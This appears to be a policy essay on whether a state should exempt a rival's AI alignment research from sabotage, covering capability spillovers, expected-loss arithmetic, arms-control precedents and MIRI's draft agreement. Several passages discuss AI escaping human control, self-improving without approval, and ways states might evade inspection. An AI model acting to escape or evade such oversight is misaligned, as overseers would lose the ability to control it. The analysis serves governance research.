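Safety research may have no single rate of capability spillover. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* contrasts two hypotheses. The first is that many dangers and safety methods appear only in the most capable models, so safety research has to stay close to the frontier. The second is that researchers can keep making important progress with weaker models. The experiments on data filtering and adversarial training used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which fits the second hypothesis for those subjects. But if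 the first is right about a subject such as deception, research on it will happen mostly inside leading companies, where findings can reach capability teams quickly and outsiders see least. Low spillovers from work on small open models would then be a poor guide to the spillovers from that research.

A better estimate would start with every safety paper from a particular year, regardless of what became of it, and trace which ones later capability research used. Citations and published training recipes would show some of this use, but not what companies adopted without saying so.

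## Whether the record justifies refusing an exemption

State B's analysts would have to compare cases that differ in motive, size and how well anyone can document them. The last row of the table covers safety work that added little capability.

| Case | Motive | Kind of spillover | Size | Evidence | Without the safety work | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Safety, and wider use of reinforcement learning | Easier access to existing abilities; sales and investment | Large for usefulness, disputed for investment | Strong for usefulness, weak for investment | A similar method, probably within months | OpenAI first, then developers everywhere |
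| AI feedback | Safety, and cheaper changes to training goals | Cheaper, faster labels | Moderate | Strong on cost | A similar method, probably within months | Any developer with a capable model |
| Process supervision | Better mathematics, and safety | Better choice among answers; possibly reasoning models | Moderate for the first, unknown for the second | Strong for the first, thin for the second | Reasoning models anyway | OpenAI, and users of its public labels |
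| Induction heads | Safety | A test for new architectures | Small | Good | Similar tests, a little later | Academic groups and open-model developers |
| Automated alignment research | Safety, in companies that also automate capability research | AI systems that do research | Possibly very large | Early | Much the same systems, built for capability research | Mostly the company that owns the systems |
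| Data filters and misuse classifiers | Preventing misuse | Easier release of risky models | Little or none in capability | Good, though mostly from small models | About the same capabilities | The developer and the public |

RLHF is the only case with a large, well-measured gain, and that gain was in usefulness. Automated alignment research would worry B more, but it is too new to have much of a record. B would have to extrapolate a long way, from methods that improved products to a programme that might produce AI systems that can do research.

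### Gains that both sides shared

B's companies shared in most of these gains because A's researchers published the methods. DeepSeek used AI feedback within about two years of Anthropic's paper, and anyone can download OpenAI's step labels. Chinese researchers also helped produce some American safety work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of these papers have no foreign authors. Ideas have also travelled from China to America, including residual networks, a major advance in deep learning that came from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing in 2015.

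Chinese models have meanwhile stayed close to American ones. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI competition, Zhou Li (周力, 2026) cites Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 for anyone to download. It came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking. Zhou thinks the gap at the frontier is still narrowing. Published safety methods may have contributed little to China's progress, but they evidently didn't leave it further behind.

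Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between safety research that advances AI everywhere and safety research that helps one state relative to its rival. They cite RLHF as a safety technique with "capability externalities", their term for spillovers. RLHF mostly advanced AI everywhere once OpenAI had published it. A secret programme could give A a large gain relative to B, even with a method no more impressive than RLHF. B can't judge from the record how large that gain would be, because nearly all the spillovers that outsiders can document come from published work.

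Some gains leak even when they are unpublished. When a company sells access to a model, outsiders can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. If A kept a system inside its own laboratories, B's companies could not copy it this way.

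How much a small secret gain would matter depends on how fast AI is advancing. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will gain a decisive lead, because China was only about six months behind when they wrote and could probably steal the models it lacked. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on their essay that a short lead in time becomes a wide gap in capability once development accelerates. If research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. A spillover of a few months hardly threatened anyone in 2022, but at that speed a country could have reason to hide one and its rivals could have reason to fear it.

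### What a declaration is worth

A can easily announce an alignment programme, and a state that wanted to disguise a capability project would make the same announcement as a sincere one. A statement is evidence of sincerity only if a liar would be less likely to make it, so B should think A about as likely to be sincere after the announcement as before.

Even a sincere programme can have a spillover. To see how the two worries combine, take some illustrative numbers, which are not estimates of anything. B thinks there is an 80% chance that A's programme is sincere. A sincere programme has a 30% chance of producing a large capability gain, and an insincere one, which is a capability project in disguise, is certain to produce one. The chance of a large gain is then

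0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.44, or 44%.

Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Chance that A is sincere | Chance of a large gain if sincere | Chance of a large gain if insincere | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 100% | 44% |
| 80% | 5% | 100% | 24% |
| 95% | 30% | 100% | 33.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 100% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 30% | 100% | 65% |
| 50% | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
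| 80% | 30% | 50% | 34% |

The history of spillovers is relevant only to the second column. When B is 95% sure that A is sincere, moving that column from 5% to 30% adds almost 24 percentage points to the overall chance, but when B is only 50% sure, the same change adds 12.5. Past spillovers therefore matter less the less B trusts A, because most of B's fear comes from the possibility of deceit. MAIM is a proposal for governments that trust each other very little, so RLHF is a minor part of the argument for them. Nobody knows the right figure for the second column, since people remember spillovers better than projects that had none.

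An exemption would also change who makes declarations. Suppose there are 100 declared alignment programmes, of which 80 are sincere and, on the first set of assumptions, 44 will produce large gains. B then promises to leave every declared programme alone, and the managers of 40 other capability projects relabel their work as alignment research. Of the 140 declared programmes, 84 will then produce large gains, or 60%. The alignment label carries some information today, but it could lose much of it once it offered protection.

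### The cost of each mistake

Whether 44% is high enough to act on depends on the harm that would come from being wrong. In Arnold's account, A may dominate B if B misses a real threat, and B may start a conflict by launching an unnecessary attack if it sees a threat that isn't there. If the target is an alignment programme, that attack would also destroy research that might have protected B from an accident with A's AI.

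Suppose B puts the harm from a large gain by A at 100 units. Sabotage would stop the programme half the time and bring retaliation with an expected loss to B of 15. B would lose another 10 if sabotage stopped a programme that was only making AI safer. If the chance of a large gain is 44%, B's expected loss from tolerating the programme is 44. Its expected loss from sabotage is 39.8, made up of 15 from retaliation, 22 from gains A makes when sabotage fails, and 2.8 from lost safety work, so B would narrowly prefer sabotage. The break-even chance is about 36%, so B would tolerate the programme in four of the seven rows above.

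The result is sensitive to the assumed loss from retaliation. If that loss is 20 instead of 15, the break-even point rises to 45% and B should tolerate the programme at 44% as well. The true loss could be far higher, given the chance of a nuclear response to a destructive cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

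B should also count only the programme's counterfactual contribution. If A's ordinary capability teams would soon have made the same advance, and that lowers the harm from 100 to 30, sabotage isn't worthwhile at any probability. The published cases suggest that a substitute would usually have come soon anyway, which weakens the argument for obstructing a programme merely because it might produce similar advances.

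### Telling defence from offence

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states that want only safety can end up threatening each other. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure of the reason and arms too, and both become less safe. Jervis thought the severity of this problem depended on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If they can tell the difference, a peaceful state can choose defensive preparations and others will be able to recognize them. When the two look the same and attack has the advantage, a combination Jervis called doubly dangerous, even peaceful states have to acquire the weapons an aggressor would want.

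MAIM assumes something close to an advantage for attack, because the first state to complete a recursion might be able to dominate the rest. In that case, it matters a lot whether B can recognize alignment research. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents is easy to recognize as defensive, and A could not use it to overtake B. A data centre full of AI researchers is more like an armoured division, which may be there to defend the country but could attack without any new equipment.

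Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. They were also easy to recognize as safety measures, because they didn't make a bomb more powerful. RLHF was harder to separate from the system it controlled, since the training that made the model follow instructions also made it more useful.

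The dilemma affects A as well. B may regard its plans for sabotage as defensive, but A sees a rival preparing to attack its data centres. Arnold adds that B could also steal A's methods through the spying it needs for monitoring, so A can't easily tell whether B is only monitoring the race or also trying to win.

### When alignment succeeds

An alignment programme with no capability spillover could still alarm B. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats a rival that keeps control of a powerful AI as a threat, as well as one that loses control of it. How much B gains or loses from A's alignment research depends on whether B is more afraid of A's AI escaping or of A using it to dominate B, and on what A does as its AI becomes safer.

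Suppose that if A builds a superintelligence, it has a 40% chance of escaping control, which B counts as a loss of 100. Otherwise A keeps control and dominates B, which B counts as a loss of 60. B's expected loss is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76. If alignment research cuts the chance of escape to 10%, the expected loss falls to 64. So if A is going to build the system regardless, B benefits from A's alignment research, even though the research makes it more likely that A will dominate B.

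But better safety may make A more willing to go ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that, without coordination, a state's decision to start a recursion depends on how likely it is to lose control. If A has a 50% chance of going ahead when its safety methods are poor and a 90% chance when they are good, better methods raise B's expected loss from 38 to 57.6. With these numbers, alignment research harms B if it raises the chance of A going ahead above about 59%.

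The argument therefore works best against a rival held back by fear of an accident. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, expect that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. If A is such a state, B has little to lose from A's alignment research and a good deal to gain. The more reckless B believes A to be, the more B should want A's alignment team to succeed.

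B's ranking of the outcomes matters too. *Superintelligence Strategy* quotes the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. A government that felt this way would put its loss from foreign domination above 100 and object to A's alignment research even if A were certain to proceed. Most governments would presumably rather survive, but their leaders might have more to lose from domination than their citizens would. Wildeford and Delaney expect China's leaders to doubt that either the country or their own regime would flourish under American domination.

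A could ease this objection by sharing its results. B's companies could then use the same methods to keep control of their own AI, which would also protect A. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share techniques that reliably reduce the risk of an AI replicating or improving itself without human approval, as long as sharing them reveals nothing sensitive. If a shared technique also made AI more capable, B would benefit too. Capabilities would advance everywhere, but A would gain little or no additional advantage over B.

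### What Beijing and Washington make of safety claims

Chinese writers have stated the common interest in strong terms. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. In Qing Yuan's account, these risks spread quickly across borders and no country can contain them alone. A government that believed this would have good reason to hope that its rival's alignment research worked.

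The same essay contains reasons for suspicion. Qing Yuan complains that some countries have split the AI supply chain with export controls and formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, and that the great powers trust each other less as a result. He asks states to oppose anyone who puts their own security above that of others, and calls for faster development and open-source sharing of trustworthy AI and risk-detection technology. A secret American alignment programme would be almost the opposite. Qing Yuan wants safety red lines that nobody may cross, but doesn't specify them or discuss how to treat a rival's safety research.

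It is hard to know how closely the essay reflects the leadership's thinking. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers may still take it as the journal's own view, and the essay doesn't call for slowing down. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. If the government shares that outlook, it will worry less than MAIM assumes about escape and total domination, and more about ordinary economic and military advantage.

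Other Chinese sources express similar concern about control. In an interview with Pekingnology, the policy scholar Xue Lan called loss of control the most worrying category of AI risk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar official statements, including one that calls on the international community to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". Jia and Wang (2026), in *Governing AI before it governs us*, suggest that cooperation start with technical safety standards, which they see as the least that states should be able to agree on.

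Beijing has received American warnings about safety more coldly. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay calling for slower capability gains. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China but also warned of grave danger if China took the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres.

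Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* acknowledged that the essay looked like a statement about safety, but called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at containing China. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributed Amodei's position to business rivalry.

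A commentary published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a subtler version of this complaint. It argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents American technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. That could be true even if the risks are real, since a company can benefit from a warning it sincerely believes.

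In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wants it from China while denying China the most advanced computing power. An exemption for alignment research would pose the same difficulty for Beijing, because China would be promising to leave American data centres alone while American policy kept it from building comparable ones.

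Americans have their own doubts about the other side. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) expect states to cheat on safety agreements when their security or prosperity is at risk, and think such agreements will never bind "illiberal nations". They add that people can't agree on what an aligned model is even within one country, so an international rule about alignment would be hard to write. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) treats China's advanced AI as in itself a serious and growing threat to American security. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

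None of these officials argued that the other side's alignment research would make its AI more capable. The Chinese complaints were about containment and commercial motives. Bucknall and colleagues, who are researchers rather than officials, come closest to the spillover argument, but they mainly discuss what a state might give away by cooperating with a rival, whereas B worries about what A might gain by working alone. If B's government regards safety talk as a means of containment, it already doubts A's sincerity, and evidence about RLHF would add little to that doubt.

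### Companies founded for safety

The histories of OpenAI and Anthropic may be better evidence against an exemption than any single method. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In its 2018 charter, it argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affected society. In 2021, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic to put more emphasis on safety. Both companies now build some of the world's most capable models. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Anthropic's cybersecurity model Mythos alarmed American officials enough that they started talking to China about guardrails.

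This can happen even when everyone involved is sincere. A laboratory that wants to study the dangers of advanced AI needs access to advanced AI. It also needs money, which it can get by selling its models. If, for illustration, a sincere organization had a one-in-ten chance each year of deciding that it must build frontier models, 41% of such organizations would have done so within five years. An exemption without an end date would still cover them. Unlike a spillover from a method, which happens once, an organization that changes course can keep producing capability gains for as long as it exists.

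The two companies are less convincing as evidence for the strong claim. Neither ever described itself as only an alignment programme. OpenAI said from the beginning that it intended to build advanced AI, so a rival that read its public statements would not have mistaken it for a group of safety researchers. The two are also the most famous organizations of their kind, while many safety groups have never trained a frontier model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved in the opposite direction. It was founded in 2000 to build advanced AI and now warns against doing so.

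People abroad may also see safety-minded companies differently. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. He fears a future in which a few companies control most resources. He says he keeps working on AI because other companies' models would replace him even if he stopped. Liu doesn't speak for China's government. But he objects to who would control the AI, so evidence that Anthropic's alignment research was sincere and had no capability spillovers would not answer his objection.

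### How much a rival can see

All of these calculations depend on B knowing roughly what A is doing, which Arnold doubts. Governments tend to watch chips, computing power and data centres, but progress can also come from better algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Spillovers from safety research are especially hard to spot from outside, because most of them are changes of method. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, for example, took less than 2% as much computing power as pretraining, too little for satellites to detect.

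The task is harder because a breakthrough could come and go before an intelligence service understood it, and because A's frontier research may take place at a dozen companies with several sites each. Arnold also describes a possible false alarm, in which American analysts might see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud-computing service. Wildeford and Delaney add that if A advances in small steps, B may never find one that seems large enough to justify a response.

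Inspection would help only if A permitted it. McBride and Thierer think checking whether a rival's systems were aligned would require deep access to its models, data and code, which no state is likely to grant. They note that even the first government AI safety institutes had trouble getting early access from companies in friendly countries.

B may be able to see more in some places than in others, though. Arnold considers American laboratories much easier to spy on than Chinese ones, while Americans can examine China's open models. Much alignment research is also public, so B can read it without spying.

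Even mediocre intelligence would help B to tell programmes apart. The starting chance of a large gain is again 44%. If B's analysts correctly flag 80% of the programmes that will produce one and wrongly flag 20% of the rest, the chance rises to 76% for a programme they flag and falls to 16% for one they clear. If they correctly flag only 60% and wrongly flag 40%, the figures are 54% and 34%, which is still a useful difference. Every programme would look the same to B only if its analysts did no better than chance.

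### Refusing a blanket exemption

B has good grounds for refusing an exemption. In the earlier example, sabotage became the better choice only when the chance of a large gain reached about 36%. A much lower chance is enough to justify refusing an exemption, because refusal doesn't commit B to any response. At a 10% chance, B would not be justified in attacking the programme, but it would be unwise to rule out responding to whatever the programme became.

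Past spillovers support this conclusion, but it does not depend on them. RLHF is an example of sincere researchers producing a commercially important advance whose wider usefulness they foresaw. Even if RLHF had never helped anyone, B would have enough reason to refuse, because an exemption would attract capability projects disguised as safety work and would cover automated alignment research, including a programme that amounted to an intelligence recursion.

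The best reply on A's behalf is that refusal can harm B too. If A's laboratories fear sabotage, they may do less alignment work or do it in secret, which would raise the chance of an accident. This harm would be serious if B's red lines were so vague that ordinary alignment research seemed to cross them. If B drew the line at intelligence recursion, most of that research would continue, and the programmes still affected would be ones that B has reason to watch.

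Some defenders of an exemption might also argue that the known spillovers were modest and mostly reached everyone. That is largely true of the published cases, but a blanket exemption would extend to future programmes, which may be secret and staffed by AI.

### Treating every programme as capability development

The record does not support this stronger position, which requires alignment programmes to be as likely to produce a large capability gain as capability programmes of the same size. Suppose a capability programme has an 80% chance of producing a large gain, and sincere alignment work has a 30% chance. If there is an 80% chance that A is sincere, and a 20% chance that its declared alignment programme is really a capability programme, then the declared programme has a 40% chance of producing a large gain, half that of the capability programme.

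The published cases also suggest a real difference between the two. Data filters, misuse classifiers and interpretability research added little to capabilities, and B could have seen this about most of the work when the papers came out.

The drawbacks of unnecessary suspicion weaken the remaining precautionary case for the strong position, which is that B can survive such suspicion but not a missed recursion. Intelligence services have limited staff, and analysts who track every interpretability team have less time for the data centres. A would also lose a reason to keep its safety work separate and visible, since B would give it no credit for doing so. If B acted on its suspicion, it would be attacking the research most likely to prevent an accident that could kill B's own citizens. A could then treat B's alignment programmes the same way.

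The strong position is most nearly right about large automated programmes that use frontier models. B should count those systems as part of A's capacity for AI research, whatever A calls them, because A could reassign them to capability work within days. This reason depends on what the systems can do now, so it would be just as good if no safety method had ever improved a product.

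## Exemption rules that do not depend on declared purpose

B has good reason to refuse a promise that depends on the word "alignment". A's researchers still want to know what they can do without provoking B, and B wants some of their work to go ahead. Arms-control negotiators have faced the same difficulty with explosions, germs and poisons, which have both peaceful and military uses.

### Peaceful explosions and protective poisons

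On 18 May 1974, India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase had some basis, since American and Soviet engineers had spent years testing nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and India maintained that it had honored that condition. But a device that can move earth can also destroy a city, and India openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

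The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the same ambiguity by limiting the size of explosions. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1976 they applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions, so neither country could avoid it by calling a weapons test peaceful.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, what a state may hold depends on its purpose. The convention bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but the convention sets no numerical limit on the amount and provides no routine inspections. After joining, the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization, Biopreparat.

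The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also allows protective work, because armies need nerve agent to test gas masks. But a state may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals at a time, and may make them for protective purposes only in small, declared facilities that international inspectors visit. A state that lied about its purpose would still be limited to one tonne, compared with the roughly 40,000 tonnes in Russia's declared stockpile.

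A limit like that lets B tolerate A's protective work without believing what A says about it. But AI research fits this model imperfectly. A tonne of nerve agent can't become more than a tonne, but a team with only ten chips might find a training method that makes ten thousand chips more productive. A limit on computing power would therefore also need some rule about ideas.

### The MIRI draft agreement

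Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) tried to write both kinds of rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and published the draft in November 2025. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A technical body would set the detailed limits, and either country could veto its decisions.

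Under one clause, unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A laboratory therefore could not defend itself by proving that it only wanted to make AI obedient.

The training limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. A developer could use up to 10²² FLOP to train a model without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would have to submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft bans anything larger. The ceiling is 10²³ for further training of models that predate the agreement.

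Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The upper threshold is strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Training runs that need approval could use only techniques on a list kept by the technical body. An inspector would not have to judge whether an unfamiliar method was dangerous or why anybody wanted it. A run that used an unlisted method could not start, and finding such a method in the code would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

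Limits on computing power would become less effective if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After *t* years at that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP would match a run of 3ᵗ × 10²² FLOP today. After about 4.2 years, when 3ᵗ = 100, it would match the largest run the draft now allows (10²⁴ FLOP), and developers could train such a model without notifying anyone.

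Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research itself. It covers better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase capability or reduce the computation required, as well as ways of spreading training over unmonitored sites and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Officials would classify this research as either "controlled", which people could do if they let officials monitor and review it, or "banned", which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish. Scher and colleagues do not specify which topics belong in which class. They leave people free to work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, if the work does not advance general abilities.

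To enforce the research rules, Article IX would have American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring fields, and track where they are employed. The officials would also place permanent auditors in organizations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, although some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

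Each government would also set up a secure way for people to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. An alignment researcher who found that a safety method made training much cheaper could then report the result securely instead of publishing it in a journal.

The draft gives alignment research neither a general exemption nor a general ban, and Article VIII does not mention it. Studying the internals of an existing model would normally be legal, but a better training method would be restricted even if a safety team had invented it. Olsson and colleagues could therefore have published their study of induction heads, but work on the H3 architecture, which drew on that study, would probably have been restricted.

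Article IV comes closest to an exemption. It lets the technical body make exceptions to the training limits for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions could allow supervised training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the body would grant them at its discretion and either government could veto them. The plan still depends on alignment research going well, because Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after the field has spent years successfully solving alignment problems.

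### Earlier safety methods under the draft rules

The table applies the draft to RLHF, process supervision and two kinds of automated alignment research. The outcomes are inferred from the draft's wording, and the technical body might decide differently.

| Work | Training limits | Research rules | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for InstructGPT | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the reporting threshold | A better way to train general-purpose models | Legal to run; the research controlled, or possibly banned |
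| Process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Further training of GPT-4, legal up to 10²³ FLOP | A better way to choose among answers, tested on mathematics | Probably controlled |
| Nine agents on a small alignment problem | Far below every limit | Some of their methods could improve training generally | Experiments legal; some methods controlled |
| A data centre of agents training frontier successors | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Aims at better general-purpose models | Banned |

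OpenAI used about 65 petaflop/s-days, or 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, to turn the largest GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about four days. RLHF would therefore have fallen below the training limits and gone unnoticed. Article VIII might still have applied to it, but officials would have had to decide in advance whether easier access to existing abilities counts as a gain in capability.

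The agreement's effect on process supervision would have depended on when it took effect. OpenAI built its large graders from GPT-4, which outside estimates put well above 10²⁴ FLOP. An agreement already in force would have prevented GPT-4, while a later one would have let OpenAI keep the model and train a grader from it. The grader didn't change the model that wrote the solutions, but Scher and colleagues want the research ban to cover better ways of using models as well as training them.

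Using the grader's scores to reward a general reasoning model would fall more clearly under Article VIII. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1 would too, although it used no step grading and was not presented as safety work. Covering R1's training is an advantage of judging methods by their effects, since B has at least as much reason to worry about it as about OpenAI's grader.

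The example of the nine Claude agents shows a gap in the draft. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning their 4-billion-parameter student on ten million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The agents could do this 40,000 times before their total reached 10²² FLOP. The draft also sets no limit on the computation the agents use to think and write code.

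Scher and colleagues knew about this weakness. They wrote that it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 were capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. Once AI could automate much of AI research, they warned, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. Officials could still forbid agents to work on banned topics, but they would have to examine what the agents were doing. Anthropic's 14-day wait is hard to check for the same reason.

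### What a ban would cost safety research

Some safety researchers think a research ban would badly slow alignment research. They want more capable models both to study and to use as research assistants. On this view, a few years of work with powerful AI under tight control could achieve more than decades with weak AI. Officials might also draw the boundary between banned and permitted research badly, and researchers who faced severe penalties for crossing it would avoid even permitted work near it.

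Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary here because progress in algorithms would make any limit on chips ineffective. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow. They also doubt that AI can do the alignment research in time. Early human-level systems may not solve the problem quickly, more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and people may be unable to trust or control either. They call relying on AI for this research "an irresponsible gamble" and prefer a long halt, which would give people time to be careful.

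That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to build stronger AI to do alignment research. It is less helpful to researchers who want to try new training methods on existing models. A new method like RLHF would be a way of training general-purpose AI, and these researchers could not tell from the draft whether it would be legal. The technical body could help by approving alignment methods quickly and explaining its decisions, but a government that suspected a spillover could veto any addition to the list.

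A much lighter rule would forbid only the most dangerous activity. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that scientists from several countries have called for a ban on AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval. Such a ban would not have restricted RLHF or process supervision, because people ran both projects.

But approval is easy to fake. A manager who approved 10,000 experiments in an eight-hour day would spend less than three seconds on each. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also points out that the original MAIM proposal never precisely defined its red line.

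A numerical limit, like the one-tonne limit on nerve agent, would make such a rule easier to apply. For instance, states might allow automated alignment research up to ten agent workdays for each human workday. OpenAI's research organization, with a ratio of 3.1 in August 2026, would have been well within that limit, and a data centre with hardly any staff would have exceeded it. A could pad its payroll with people who did nothing, so inspectors would have to find out whether the staff really directed the work. Even within the limit, a small team of agents could make an important discovery.

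### What inspectors could miss

At declared sites, inspectors could measure electricity use and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun a sample of the jobs the operator claims its chips performed. If one in 100 of those claims is false, rerunning 300 randomly chosen jobs gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false claim.

A state might do better to cheat with undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions about chip speed, 100 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. The resulting model would be no larger than the biggest legal one, but its developers could have used methods not on the approved list, which is what a state with a secret algorithm would want.

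Interviews might reveal that a well-known researcher had stopped publishing and could not convincingly account for the past year. They would be less likely to reveal an idea the researcher wanted to keep secret, especially since an official from the researcher's own government could be in the room. The draft therefore offers whistleblowers protection and asylum.

It also provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections per country each year. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections harder to block, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's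 first 25 years.

METR's 2026 study of research at Anthropic was a small trial of embedded auditing. But Anthropic had invited METR, and would probably show less to an auditor sent by a rival government. Technical methods for verifying AI systems from training to deployment are also at an early stage. The Center for AI Safety co-hosted a workshop on their foundations this year.

### What rivals could work on together

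A and B might have to develop verification tools jointly, since neither would readily trust equipment that the other designed alone. Bucknall and colleagues consider the risks of such cooperation. Joint safety research might advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help a country's rival more than the country itself. It might expose secrets about other technology, such as weak points in the country's digital infrastructure. It could also let the rival do damage, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

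Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. A tool that confirms how much computation a training run used does not help anyone train a better model, because it only checks an existing claim. Verification tools still carry some risks. Engineers may need to know how a chip works before they can monitor it, and inspectors may notice how a data centre protects itself. A partner could also build a flaw into a tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find bugs.

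Shared protocols might set out how to report an AI accident, or what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. The usual problem is political, because governments and companies try to tilt international standards in their favour.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. Chips lent for safety experiments could train almost anything, and software that speeds up safety research may speed up other research too. But partners can watch activity on a shared system, which makes it harder for one of them to gain a large lead there unnoticed.

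Evaluations only measure what a model can do, but the people who run them often try to get the best possible performance out of it, and their techniques may then improve products. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now include the instruction in the standing prompts of their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability would also give a rival a goal to work toward, and joint testing may require access to the models. Tests for bias or false statements are less sensitive.

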